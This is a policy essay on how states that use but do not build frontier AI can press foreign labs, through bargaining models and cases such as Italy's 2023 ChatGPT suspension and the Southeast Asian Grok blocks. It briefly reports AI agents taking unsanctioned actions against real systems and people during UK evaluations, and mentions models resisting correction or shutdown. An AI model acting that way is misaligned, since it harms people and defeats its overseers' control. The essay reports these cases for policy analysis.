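# What states that use but do not build frontier AI can require of foreign developers

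## Which states build frontier AI and which only use it

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns from very large amounts of data, such as text and images, and can then do many kinds of work, from writing software to summarising a court file. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. People use them in most of the world, but nearly all the companies that train them are headquartered in the United States or China. Governments elsewhere have to work out what they want from those companies and what they can get.

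"Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a proxy. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as published by the California Department of Technology, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The European Union's heavier duties start at 10²⁵. Such thresholds are a crude measure of capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model can make up for a smaller training run by working longer on each answer, so that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴. But outsiders can estimate how much computation went into training a model even when the company publishes nothing.

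In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta as probably the five developers with the most computing power. All five are American companies or divisions of them. The main Chinese developers, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, have less hardware.

### Many companies, two countries

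The United States and China account for most of the models on two recent lists, but the lists differ on which country leads. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's yearly survey, credits American organisations with 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones with 30 and South Korean ones with five. France, Canada and the United Kingdom had one each. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, covers a larger set of 164 models, of which 79 are Chinese, 68 are American and 17 come from all other countries.

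The same study measures concentration with the index that competition authorities use, which squares each participant's percentage share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a score above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated under American merger guidelines. The models of 2025 score about 490 when grouped by developer, but roughly 4,000 when grouped by country, from the American and Chinese shares alone. A ministry in Seoul or Tokyo can therefore choose among a dozen suppliers, but nearly all of them are subject to the American or Chinese government.

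Cost largely determines which states build frontier AI. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the standard unit for frontier work in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. A rich state could pay for one such cluster, but it would soon have to pay for a bigger one, in competition with firms that spend far more. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times its 2025 figure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, held only marginal shares of the world's AI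 clusters when Epoch AI counted them in May 2025.

### What makes a deployer state

Much of the literature calls the remaining countries "AI middle powers", without agreeing on who they are. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, uses the term for most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Chatham House, the London policy institute, uses it for countries that cannot compete with those two but still aim to influence how AI develops. These definitions rely on wealth and ambition, which are weak indicators of what a government can make a foreign company do.

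*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some hold over how companies deploy their models, through its market, its regional influence or its rule-making. "Deployer state" is a plainer name. The definition covers Japan and the European Union, as well as Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft bills contain some of the most demanding duties for developers outside Europe. The counterpart of a deployer state is the home state, where a lab has its headquarters and whose government can regulate the lab directly.

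Schwab and colleagues test one part of this definition by asking whether any developer headquartered in the country had trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. How much weight a country needs as a market or rule-maker is a matter of judgment. Four countries are close enough to the boundary to be worth checking.

France has Mistral, whose largest model, Large 4, came out in October 2026, after the cut-off date. Mistral trained it for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). To reach 10²⁶ operations in that time, each chip would have had to sustain nearly 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the hardware's rated maximum in 8-bit arithmetic. Training runs rarely sustain even half the maximum, so Large 4 very probably falls short of 10²⁶.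 Mistral reports that it has the best score on a demanding coding test among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But in blind comparisons on coding tasks, graders preferred its answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time.

The Canadian company Cohere trains and releases general-purpose models in Toronto, but outside estimates of its computing power also place it below the threshold.

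The United Kingdom is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If DeepMind counts as a developer in its own right, Britain hosts a frontier lab. Stanford HAI credits DeepMind's models to Google, Epoch AI treats the lab as a division that uses Google's computers, and Schwab and colleagues keep Britain in their sample. Treating DeepMind as part of Google seems right for questions of bargaining, since the parent company in California controls the budget and the chips. Still, a British law on training would reach researchers and managers in the country, which a Japanese law would not. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) ranks Britain third in the world for planned AI data-centre capacity in 2030, though with 1.4 gigawatts against 35.3 in the United States. Hosting data centres gives a state some say over land and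 power, but much less over the company that rents the machines.

Korea is the third-largest producer of notable models. Its science ministry now counts eight for 2025 and another four for the first half of 2026, figures that the Washington think tank Brookings repeats in *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Brookings judges these models not on a par with the best American and Chinese systems, so Korea remains among the states that use frontier AI but do not build it.

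The labels "home state" and "deployer state" describe a relation between one state and one lab. France is Mistral's home state and a deployer state towards OpenAI. If Mistral trained its next model with more than 10²⁶ operations, France would drop out of Schwab and colleagues' sample, but its position towards OpenAI would change only because French customers would have a better alternative than they have now.

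### Training, release and use

A rule can apply to a model's training, release or use. During training, the lab picks the data, runs the computation and tunes how the model behaves. At release, it decides whether to offer the model, to whom, and after what tests. A bank, a hospital or a private person then uses the model.

Only the home state has direct power over training, because the company and its managers, and usually its data centres, are inside its jurisdiction. That power also extends to release. According to Brookings, an American export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody until the government lifted the controls. No deployer state could have given that order. A home state will not necessarily use this power for safety. *Toward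 a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal government that has actively opposed attempts by American states to regulate frontier AI.

A deployer state has as much power over the use of AI as any other government. Hospitals that use AI need the state's licence, and banks that use it have assets in the country. Schwab and colleagues found that most of the rules these states have written apply to the firms and agencies that use AI.

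States that only use frontier AI have partial control over its release. Japan cannot forbid a Californian company to release a model to the world, but it can set conditions for selling that model in Japan, such as test results, documentation or a named local representative. This power is indirect because the company can choose not to sell there. It is weaker still for open-weight models, because once the files are on the internet there may be no seller to hold to the conditions.

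A deployer state can tax subscriptions and make a developer's local subsidiary register, but it cannot stop a training run in Texas. Schwab and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they describe frontier labs as companies that a deployer state "cannot license or tax".

This limit applies even to the European Union, which has gone furthest in regulating AI. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) maps legal duties onto the stages of a model's life and finds that the AI Act is enforced most heavily at the deployment stage. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to test them and disclose information, but these duties only produce evidence about design choices and don't subject the choices themselves to outside review.

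### Why the order of events matters

The capabilities that worry governments most are help with biological or chemical weapons, skill at breaking into computer systems, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. As Schwab and colleagues explain, a model acquires these in training, and every product built on it inherits them. According to the lifecycle study, the underlying design choices are difficult or impossible to reverse once training ends. A Korean rule for hospitals can govern how Korean hospitals use a model, but it can't stop an attacker abroad from using the same model against them.

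Fine-tuning and heavier computation at the time of use can still raise a model's capabilities after training, as *Beyond Training* argues. A lab that runs the model on its own servers can also add filters or refuse suspicious customers at any time. Conditions on release and use can therefore reduce some of the danger, provided the model stays on those servers. Deployer states can also test models themselves. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that can test frontier models but not retrain them, disclosed nineteen occasions, across ten evaluation runs, on which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

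Leicht, in the later writings that Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that middle-power rules were never more than a marginal constraint on frontier development, that trying to constrain it has become counterproductive, and that these states should focus on governing deployment instead. If he is right, the labs and two governments will decide the properties of a model that matter most for catastrophic harm. He would be wrong if a deployer state could make some demands that a lab would rather meet than refuse. A lab may readily name a local representative, but retraining a model or holding it back for another government's tests is a much greater burden. A deployer state therefore needs to consider both whether a foreign lab will meet a demand and whether making it could lead to lost investment, trade retaliation or loss of access to the models.

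### Korea, Japan and Singapore

Three Asian states make good test cases because all are prosperous and technically advanced and host no frontier lab, but they have approached regulation differently. Schwab and colleagues judge that Korea's approach differs from the voluntary tools of the other two as much as either differs from the European Union's approach.

South Korea has about 52 million people and an industry that frontier AI labs depend on. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron are the only suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Several Korean companies also train their own large models with state support. A general AI statute places binding duties on developers, and the decree under it sets a compute threshold.

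Japan is the largest market of the three, with about 123 million people and one of the world's five biggest economies. It is stronger in robotics, precision machinery and the materials that chipmakers need than in general-purpose models. Noetra, a new venture with 44 companies and organisations as investors, is developing models for robots and factories and plans to run them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings points out that using these chips leaves the venture exposed to American jurisdiction. Japanese ministries prefer guidance to penalties, though an interviewee told Schwab and colleagues that firms take such guidance to mean "obey".

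Singapore has about six million people, so it offers little as a consumer market. But companies put regional offices there, and Stanford HAI ranks it with Switzerland as highest in the world for AI researchers and developers per head. It also accounts for 7% of global trade in AI-related goods, ahead of Korea's 6% and Japan's 3%, according to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade reported by The Asset. A good part of Singapore's trade in these goods presumably only passes through its port. Its regulators rely mainly on voluntary frameworks and testing tools, with a few binding statutes.

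## Leverage as a bargain between a state and a lab

A deployer state has leverage over a lab when it can get the lab to do something it would not otherwise do, because refusing would leave the lab worse off than complying. The first half of that definition follows the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957). In Dahl's example, a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who makes drivers turn when they would have gone straight does have power over them. Dahl measures power as the difference between the probability of an action with and without the attempt to influence it. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance once the professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over whether he reads it is 0.98.

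A government can easily end up demanding something that developers would do anyway. California's law already makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. If Korea demanded the same document and received it, Korea's leverage would be close to zero, at least while California's law remained in force. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, is similarly unsure how much transparency the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models adds to what California requires.

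Legal authority is the right to give an order. A state can have it without leverage, for instance when a court rules against a company with no sales or assets in the country. It can also have leverage without legal authority, if a company complies with an informal request because it fears what the ministry might do later. Most of the rules in deployer states lack legal force. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on the results.

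Influence also includes persuasion. If government scientists show a lab that a new test catches real faults, the lab may adopt the test because it works, regardless of any penalty for refusing. Market size, by contrast, is what Dahl would call a base of power, meaning a resource that has no effect until somebody uses it. Japan can use its large consumer market, for example, by threatening to bar a product from sale. The same base may be ample for one demand and useless for another, so it makes little sense to ask how much leverage Japan has without specifying the demand.

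### Dependence and outside options

The classic account of power through trade is Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examines how Nazi Germany gained power over the smaller economies of south-eastern Europe. Hirschman argued that a country's ability to stop trading gives it influence over any partner that the interruption would hurt. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Both countries gained from the trade, but only Bulgaria would have been seriously harmed by losing it. The damage also depends on how long the weaker side would need to find other partners. Firms that depend on the trade will also lobby their own government to stay on good terms with the stronger partner.

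*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade and the New Geoeconomics* (Debaere, 2025) connects the book to current research on how governments use economic strength to influence foreign entities they do not directly control. A frontier lab is one such entity. If it earns 2% of its revenue in Korea while Korean banks and programmers use its model all day, Korea is in Bulgaria's position. But a Korean bank can move from one American lab to another within weeks or months, whereas Bulgaria had no comparable alternative to Germany. Korea's dependence is much more serious if all the American labs withdraw together, for example on their government's orders.

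States can use trade to prepare for such an interruption, which Hirschman called the supply effect. In an essay on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen identifies the same effect in today's stockpiles of rare earths and efforts to make more semiconductors at home. A sovereign model, which a country develops with state backing to depend less on foreign models, serves the same purpose.

How much such a model would help in a negotiation is less obvious. An outside option is what a party falls back on if the bargain fails. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) analyses two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a sum and who lose a little with every round of delay. If they are equally patient and the rounds are short, they split the sum about evenly. If one party has an outside option worth 30% of the sum, its share does not change, because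 the other party knows it would not give up half the sum for 30%. If the outside option is worth 60%, the other party has to concede 60%.

Economists had often treated any outside option as the starting point of the bargain, so that even a poor one improved its owner's terms. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this view against the strategic prediction that an option counts only if its owner would take it, and reported that the strategic prediction performed well.

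A state therefore gains nothing by threatening to switch to a domestic model that is clearly worse than the foreign one. The domestic model can still help by making delay easier to bear. If hospitals can run on it for a few months, the ministry can hold out longer in a dispute, and in the alternating-offers model of bargaining the more patient side gets better terms. When rounds are very short and each side discounts future gains at a constant rate, a side whose discount rate is twice the other's gets only a third of the sum being divided.

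In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht estimated that a group of allied states would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model that could compete with the foreign ones, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion.

### When the lab complies

A simple model of the bargain needs nine quantities. "Closure" here means the state bars the lab from selling its AI models in the country.

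| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | The lab's cost of complying |
| P | The further cost to the lab if other states copy the demand |
| q | The chance, in the lab's estimate, that the state will enforce |
| F | The fine |
| V | The lab's profit from the market |
| G | What the state gains by carrying out its threat |
| L | Users' loss of the service |
| I | Lost investment |
| R | The cost of retaliation by the home state |

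The lab complies when C + P < q × F if the state threatens a fine, or when C + P < q × V if it threatens closure. Because the lab can always leave, it never loses more than V, unless the state can seize assets the lab leaves behind. A $1 billion fine in a market worth $200 million is therefore in effect a closure.

These illustrative figures cover one year. Let V be $200 million and C $5 million, which might pay for a local office and some extra documentation. If each of twenty other states has a 10% chance of making the same demand at the same cost, P is $10 million. Complying then costs the lab $15 million, and a threat of closure works if the lab puts q above 7.5%, so the state can succeed even if the lab thinks closure is unlikely.

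A fine of about $20,000, roughly the maximum under Korea's AI statute, would not give the lab enough reason to comply even if it were certain to pay, because compliance costs 750 times as much. The same fine imposed every day for a year would total $7.3 million, still less than half the cost of compliance.

Suppose instead that complying would cost the lab $300 million, perhaps because it would have to retrain a model for this one country. The most the lab can lose by refusing is $200 million, so it will not comply at any value of q, however determined the government is. It will either leave at once or keep selling without complying until the state shuts it out. A state that wants such a change needs a bigger market or partners.

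P, the cost of setting a precedent, matters most for small countries because it does not shrink with the size of the country. In a market worth $20 million, the demand that cost $15 million works only if q is above 75%. Without P, the same demand would cost $5 million and work if q were above 25%. A lab may therefore turn Singapore down because of what Indonesia or Brazil would ask for next.

P can also be close to zero. A lab that has written a safety report for one government can send it to twenty others for little more than the cost of translation.

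### When the state carries out its threat

A state gains by carrying out its threat only if G is greater than L + I + R. L can be much larger than the lab's lost profit, because people often value a service at more than they pay for it, and only part of what they pay is profit. If ten million users would each lose $50 of value in a year, L is $500 million, two and a half times the profit that the lab would lose. In a dispute over a missing local office, G is far smaller than L alone, even before investors or the home state react. G is larger if the model is dangerous, but the increase is limited because closing the market does not keep the model from attackers abroad.

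Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, examined threats of this kind, which the threatening party would have no reason to carry out once they had failed. Binmore and colleagues assume that a rational opponent ignores such threats. If a lab believes the state will do these sums and act on them, it sets q at zero, and even the $5 million demand fails.

A smaller threat is easier to believe. Suspending the service for three months would cost the lab $50 million, so the demand works if q is above 30%, and users would lose about $125 million instead of $500 million. Competition between labs reduces the state's costs much further. If users can switch to a rival model that is nine-tenths as good, their loss falls to about $12.5 million. The suspended lab still loses $50 million, and some customers may never come back. A deployer state is therefore in a much stronger position against one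 lab than against all of them, because L returns to its full size if every lab refuses to follow a rule.

R is harder to control, because the home state can choose where to retaliate. In the interview with Reed, Leicht says that if allied states tried to build their own frontier model, Washington could respond with tariffs on unrelated goods or by cutting intelligence cooperation. It could do the same in response to a rule it disliked. Schelling describes a partial defence in his example of a negotiation over tariffs on cheese and cars. If the negotiators have no authority to discuss any other tariff, the other side cannot easily use one to threaten them. An independent regulator with no say over trade has some of this protection, but it is of little use when one head of government can take the dispute directly to another.

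### Making a threat believable

Schelling's main claim is that bargaining power often comes from the ability to bind oneself. A buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house can get it for $16,000 if he first makes an enforceable $5,000 bet that he will not pay more. The seller then knows that the buyer will refuse a higher price. Schelling applies the same reasoning to governments. An executive free to make the best deal it can may end up conceding, because its partners expect it to prefer a bad deal to none. It can hold firm if a statute fixes its position and the legislature will not meet in time to change the law.

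For AI rules, this favours a statute that requires, rather than allows, the regulator to suspend a non-compliant service after a fixed period. Discretion is useful for correcting mistakes, but a lab will also take it as a sign that the state may back down. The risk of an inflexible rule is that, if the legislature has misjudged C and the demand costs the lab more than the market is worth, the state has committed itself to a closure that nobody wanted.

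Such commitments are also weaker than they look. In the house example, the seller can offer the person who holds the bet a little money to release the buyer. A lab can similarly bypass the regulator and appeal to the legislature or to its own government. Leicht expects this in Europe, arguing that once a provision becomes too much of a nuisance, a developer can use its own economic weight and enlist the American administration to get around it.

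If Leicht is right, q falls as C rises. Labs would accept cheap demands and fight expensive ones, and the state would be least likely to enforce the rules that cost labs the most. Suppose q is 30% for the $15 million demand but only 5% for a $60 million one. The larger demand fails because it needs a q of 30%, even though it would cost the lab less than a third of what the market is worth.

The lab can also commit itself to refusing concessions. Schelling notes that a union that deals with many plants can stake its reputation on one negotiation, while a company with a single plant cannot, and that almost everybody uses the excuse that a favour for one would have to become a favour for all. A lab that sells in a hundred countries can use this excuse with each of them. A state can use it too, since each lab will notice what the state allows the others to do, but the excuse is weaker because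 the state deals with only a dozen labs.

Publicity therefore helps the state by raising q, because a minister who announces a demand on television will find it embarrassing to retreat. It also hurts the state by raising P, because every other government hears the announcement. A private request keeps P low but makes it easy for the minister to back down. One compromise is to make the demand in public but base it on something specific to the country, such as its language or election law, so that the lab can give in without setting much of a precedent.

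### Where the sums are too simple

V is hard to estimate, even for the lab. Companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing look beyond this year's profit in Korea. If the lab expects its $200 million to grow by 30% a year, five years in the market are worth about $1.8 billion before discounting. Complying for those five years at $15 million a year costs $75 million, so a threat to close the market for the whole period works once q reaches about 4%. A lab may also stay in an unprofitable market to keep a rival out.

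A shortage of computing power, by contrast, weakens the state's leverage. Leicht told Reed in June 2026 that there were too few advanced chips on the market to supply the three million or so that an allied project would need. If a lab is also short of chips, leaving one country lets it serve more customers elsewhere. Suppose the servers that earn $200 million in Korea could earn $150 million in other countries. The lab then loses only $50 million by leaving, and q has to exceed 30% instead of 7.5%. The revenue it could earn elsewhere is its outside option, which improves whenever demand for AI grows faster than the supply of chips.

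Besides fines and closure, a lab that refuses may risk losing other things it wants from the state, such as a contract with the health service, a permit for a data centre or a friendly hearing when the next law comes up. If B is the value of what it expects to forfeit by refusing, it complies when C + P < q × F + B. With a fine of $20,000, the decision depends almost entirely on B. This may explain why companies sometimes follow guidance that carries no penalty. Withholding a contract also does the state little harm, since ordinary users keep the service and L stays near zero.

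Repeated dealings change G, because a closure that loses a state more than it gains in one dispute may still be worthwhile if it makes a dozen other labs take the next demand seriously. Schelling makes this point more generally: a threat can be credible because carrying it out would strengthen later threats. The same applies to the home state. Washington deals with dozens of foreign regulators, so it may punish one more harshly than the case deserves to discourage the rest, and R will then be larger than the lab's own losses would suggest.

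Leverage is difficult to observe directly. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so a country that has never blocked an AI service may have a great deal of leverage or none. A lab may comply out of fear or because it already planned to do the same thing. The clearest evidence comes from cases where the bargain broke down and a government blocked a service or a company left.

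## Closing the market, and companies that leave it

Labs seldom publish revenue by country, so most estimates of what a lab would lose from a closure start from the number of users.

### What one country is worth

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, according to 이데일리's *챗GPT 검색량, 구글의 20%까지 추격…주간 이용자 12억명* (2026). *ChatGPT tops 18 million users in Korea* (Nam, 2026) reports that the app had 18.76 million monthly users there in October, up 43.8% in a year. That count, from the analytics service Mobile Index, excludes people who use ChatGPT in a browser. A rival firm, WiseApp, counted 24.7 million for September, according to ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026). OpenAI publishes a figure for the European Union because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires one, but that figure covers only ChatGPT's search features.

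The table compares these numbers with the world total. The Japanese figure is based on the assumption that people there use ChatGPT as much as Koreans do. The Singaporean figure is the country's whole population, so it is an upper limit.

| Market | Monthly users | Compared with 1.2 billion weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 185.6 million | 15% |
| Japan (at the Korean rate) | 44 to 58 million | 4 to 5% |
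| Korea | 18.8 to 24.7 million | about 2% |
| Singapore (ceiling) | 6 million | 0.5% |

OpenAI told reporters on 2 December that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT through personal or business plans (송, 2026, *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*). That is about one in twelve weekly users. At the same rate, Korea would have 1.6 million subscribers, worth about $375 million a year at $20 a month. This estimate is probably too low, since OpenAI said in May 2025 that only the United States had more paying subscribers than Korea. The same calculation for the EU gives about $3.7 billion a year.

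A second estimate comes from Anthropic's accounts. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that the company's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, and 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) reports that about a third of it came from outside the United States. Revenue from all foreign countries together was therefore about $1.5 billion. Total revenue then grew to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic*.

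When Anthropic opened its Seoul office in June, it said that Koreans use its model, Claude, about 3.5 times as much per head as the world average (이, 2026, *앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동*). Korea has about 0.6% of the world's people, so it would account for roughly 2% of use. If revenue followed use, Korea would have brought in about $730 million in those nine months.

Foreign users bring in less revenue than American ones, though. According to Malay Mail (2025), nearly 80% of Claude's consumer use in September 2025 came from outside the United States, compared with a third of revenue. Correcting for that gap reduces the Korean figure to about $300 million. The correction is crude because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, not consumers.

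If Anthropic left Korea, it would lose this revenue but save the cost of serving Korean customers. According to Sacra, Anthropic's spending on computing was 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic keeps roughly the other 42% of its Korean revenue, Korea is worth between $170 million and $410 million a year to the company, a range that includes the $200 million in the earlier bargaining example. The true value may be higher because revenue is growing fast and some of the computing is used for training, which would continue if Anthropic left. Korea accounts for only 1% or 2% of Anthropic's sales.

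Counting users understates how much large customers matter to Anthropic. About 11,900 customers, each worth at least $100,000 a year, supply 74% of its revenue. In Korea, Naver, the company behind the country's main search portal, has given Anthropic's coding agent to its whole engineering organisation. Amazon, Google and other distributors handled about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025. An order closing the Korean market would therefore have to cover cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own website, and Korean companies would be the first to protest.

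Google is harder to assess. Its Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in August 2026, but people also reach Gemini through the ordinary Google app, so Mobile Index warns that its count of Gemini users in Korea may be inaccurate. Google also earns money in all these countries from search advertising and Android. A government in a dispute with Google over Gemini can therefore threaten more of the company's business, but it also has more to lose if the dispute spreads.

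In Europe the number of users also matters legally, because the Digital Services Act places extra duties on services with more than 45 million users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply.

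### Services that governments suspended

Italy was the first Western country to suspend a leading chatbot. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, used emergency powers under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, did not tell people about the collection, gave out false information about individuals and did not check users' ages. OpenAI itself blocked Italian users the next day.

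In April the Garante listed the changes OpenAI had to make by the end of the month, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after the block. By then it had published a fuller privacy notice, asked users to confirm their age and given all Europeans a form for keeping their data out of training. One demand, that people be able to have false statements about them corrected, concerned the model itself. OpenAI said this was technically impossible and offered to erase such information instead, and the Garante let the service return on those terms.

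OpenAI had little revenue at stake in Italy. In December 2024 the Garante fined it €15 million, and the company, which appealed, complained that this was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, which implies revenue of about €750,000. A market that small would not justify redesigning privacy controls. But other European regulators were looking at the same questions under the same regulation, and several had begun their own inquiries by the time the service returned. OpenAI would have had to leave the whole EU to escape the demand, so Italy had much more leverage than its own market gave it.

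DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, answered Italy differently. On 28 January the Garante asked it what data it collected and where it stored them. The next day its apps disappeared from the Italian app stores. DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but the order was hard to enforce against a company with no office or revenue in the country.

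DeepSeek, which had refused to accept one Italian regulator's jurisdiction, later accepted another's when the demand was easy to meet. Italy's competition authority opened a case in June 2025 because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that it could invent facts. The authority closed the case around the turn of the year after the company promised better warnings.

Korea got more from DeepSeek on privacy than Italy did. The Personal Information Protection Commission sent DeepSeek its questions on 31 January 2025. DeepSeek named a domestic representative on 10 February, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and followed the Commission's recommendation to stop new downloads from 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

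The Commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. The data included the text of their prompts, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. It also added a Korean privacy policy, an age check and an option to keep prompts out of training. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after a ten-week pause. The Commission used a recommendation, not an order, so the case is also evidence that a request can work when the company expects an order to follow.

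Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 after users of the social network X had made it produce sexual images of real women and of children. Malaysia's communications regulator sent X notices on 3 and 8 January and judged that the replies relied too heavily on users to report abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January under a ministerial regulation that forbids online services to facilitate prohibited content. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines within the week.

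X had already limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and that X would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal. The Philippines agreed to restore access on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove the tools in question. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, on condition that X kept to the measures it had set out in a letter.

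The three governments cannot take all the credit for X's new limits, because Britain's regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January, the day X announced the limits. The limits also worked badly. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still obtained sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the person had not consented. A government that restores a service because the company has promised changes needs a way to test whether they work.

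### Companies that left or held back

Canada's Online News Act of June 2023 required large platforms to pay news publishers for links to their work. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began removing news from both services in Canada on 1 August 2023. The government had estimated that the law would cost Meta C$62 million a year, far less than it earned in the country. But the law applied only to platforms that carried news, and Meta said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Meta could therefore drop news and stay in the Canadian market. It also avoided setting an example for other countries considering similar laws.

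Google faced the same law and also threatened to remove news, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Removing news harms a search engine much more than a social network. The government had also lowered its demand from C$172 million, its earlier figure for Google's share, and replaced an open-ended liability with a fixed sum.

Two years later Meta still carried no news in Canada. Canadian publishers suffered most. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, found that after one year the publishers had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Many Canadians had not noticed that the news was gone, so the government had little public anger at Meta to deal with or to use.

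Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, left Korea on 27 February 2024. Its chief executive said that network fees there were ten times as high as in most other countries. Korea's telecommunications rules make the sender of internet traffic pay, and a video service sends a great deal. Twitch lowered its picture quality and then stopped offering recorded video in Korea, but it was still losing money there. No official had asked it to leave or threatened to close it down. Leaving costs a company nothing when it is already losing money in a market. Two Korean services, AfreecaTV and Naver's new Chzzk, were ready to take Twitch's viewers.

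In *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, Mok (2026) reports that other foreign firms reacted to the same charges by moving their servers to neighbouring countries. He cites analysis that Korean users got slower and less reliable connections as a result. He also argues that over-zealous laws are risky for a "relatively small market" like Korea, and that its new AI statute may repeat the mistake. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because the network charges rise with every hour of video, whereas most of the AI statute's requirements for foreign labs are paperwork that costs about the same however many Koreans use the model.

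In the EU, companies have more often delayed AI products than refused to sell them. Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. The Irish data protection regulator said in June that Google had not yet given it an assessment of the privacy risks. Bard arrived in the EU in July with extra explanations and controls, and Google promised to report to the regulator after three months. This case comes closest to a condition on release, because the regulator asked for documents before the launch and Google waited until it had satisfied the request.

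Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch. It blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires Apple to make its system work with other firms' products. Meta went further in July 2024. It said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because it considered the regulatory environment unpredictable.

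Delays have continued in 2026, but their causes are not always clear. In September, OpenAI launched Dots, an assistant that continues a task after the conversation has ended. Users in the EU, Britain and Switzerland got access on 2 December (송, 2026, *오픈AI 챗GPT Dots, 월 100달러부터였던 문턱 낮춰 20달러 플러스에도 열었다*). Britain and Switzerland do not apply the EU's AI Act, so the Act cannot explain the whole delay, and an ordinary staged launch could have produced the same pattern. Korea did not have to wait, and in November it already ranked third in the world for use of Dots (이데일리, 2026, *챗GPT 출시 4년…韓 닷츠 이용 세계 3위, 질문 넘어 업무로*).

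### Why some demands worked

| Case | What the company had to do | Alternatives for users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Notices, opt-out form, age check | Few in 2023 | Back in four weeks |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Accept European privacy law | Many | Refused |
| DeepSeek in Korea | Notices, end one data transfer | Many | Back in ten weeks |
| Grok in Southeast Asia | Limit sexual images | Many | Back in about one to three weeks |
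| Meta in Canada | Pay publishers every year | Other websites | Removed news |
| Google in Canada | Pay publishers every year | Other search engines | Paid a reduced sum |
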